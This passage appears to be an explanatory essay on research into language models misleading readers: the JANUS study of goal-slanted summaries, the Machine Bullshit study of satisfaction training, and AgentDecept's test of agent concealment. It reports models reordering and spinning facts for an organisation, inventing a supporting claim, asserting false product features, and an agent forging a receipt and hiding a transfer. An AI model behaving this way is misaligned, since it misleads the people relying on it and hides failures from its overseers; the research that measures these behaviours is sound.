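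*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) directly measures how a language model's assigned goal affects its summaries. In each of 160 scenarios, a model summarises six facts for somebody making a decision, three in favour of an option and three against. The model writes one summary as a neutral helper and another on behalf of an organisation that wants a particular decision, such as an insurer that wants a family to enrol. The instructions never tell the model to deceive the reader, and everything else stays the same, so the researchers can compare the two summaries.

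The researchers tested 12 models, counting versions with step-by-step reasoning separately. The models rarely left facts out. The share of unfavourable facts they included fell only from 99.6 per cent in the neutral summaries to 98.5 per cent in the others. Order and wording changed more. The chance that a given favourable fact came before a given unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. The researchers scored each fact's wording as 1 if it favoured the organisation's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average rose by 0.20, as it would if one neutral description in five became favourable.

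In one example, an insurance plan could cost a family up to $8,900 a year in expenses. The neutral summary called this a high limit, but the enrolment version called it "just $8,900". The enrolment version also described the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net" and claimed that this kept premiums low, which wasn't among the facts. So even in a test about misleading with true statements, the models didn't always stick to them.

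The wording of all 12 models favoured the organisation. The effects were strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios, while most models showed almost none in legal ones. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step were consistently more neutral.

The measurements of wording are less certain than the counts of facts, because a small language model scored the wording, and its scores matched a human check in 79 of 100 cases. The researchers also had two people compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. These two people picked the organisation's version as the one that gave too favourable an impression in 56 per cent of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14 per cent on the 25 pairs with the lowest. So the scores measure something that readers notice, but readers often didn't find a high-scoring summary misleading.

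A reader of these summaries could protect herself by listing the facts and ignoring their order and the adjectives. If all six facts are there and she weighs them herself, the writer's motives matter much less. But the models had only six facts, and their task was to summarise them. An adviser choosing from thousands of facts could leave out nearly all the unfavourable ones without the reader noticing, and Giannouris and colleagues didn't test that case.

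Ordinary training may encourage these habits. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied training that rewards a model for answers people like. In their main experiment, an AI shopping assistant was sometimes given information on whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed the product had the feature in 68 per cent of cases where the information showed it didn't, up from 12 per cent, and in 85 per cent of cases where it had no information, up from 21 per cent. The model's estimates of the truth changed less than its claims did.

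Those claims were false or unsupported. Liang and colleagues also found that the training made paltering more common and more harmful to users, but this evidence is weaker. They tested the effect of training on only two small Llama models and used another language model to identify the paltering. People who judged the texts for paltering and other kinds of empty or evasive language agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

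To test for omission, researchers must also establish what the model knew. *AgentDecept* counts an omission as concealment only if the omitted fact was important to the task and the model demonstrably knew it. An agent that reports importing eight files and failing on two hasn't deceived anyone. An agent that forges a receipt and hides a transfer to the wrong recipient has committed one falsification and one concealment. Researchers can make these distinctions because they have a log of what the agent saw and did. Without such a log, a user who hears nothing about a failure can't tell whether the agent hid it or never noticed it.
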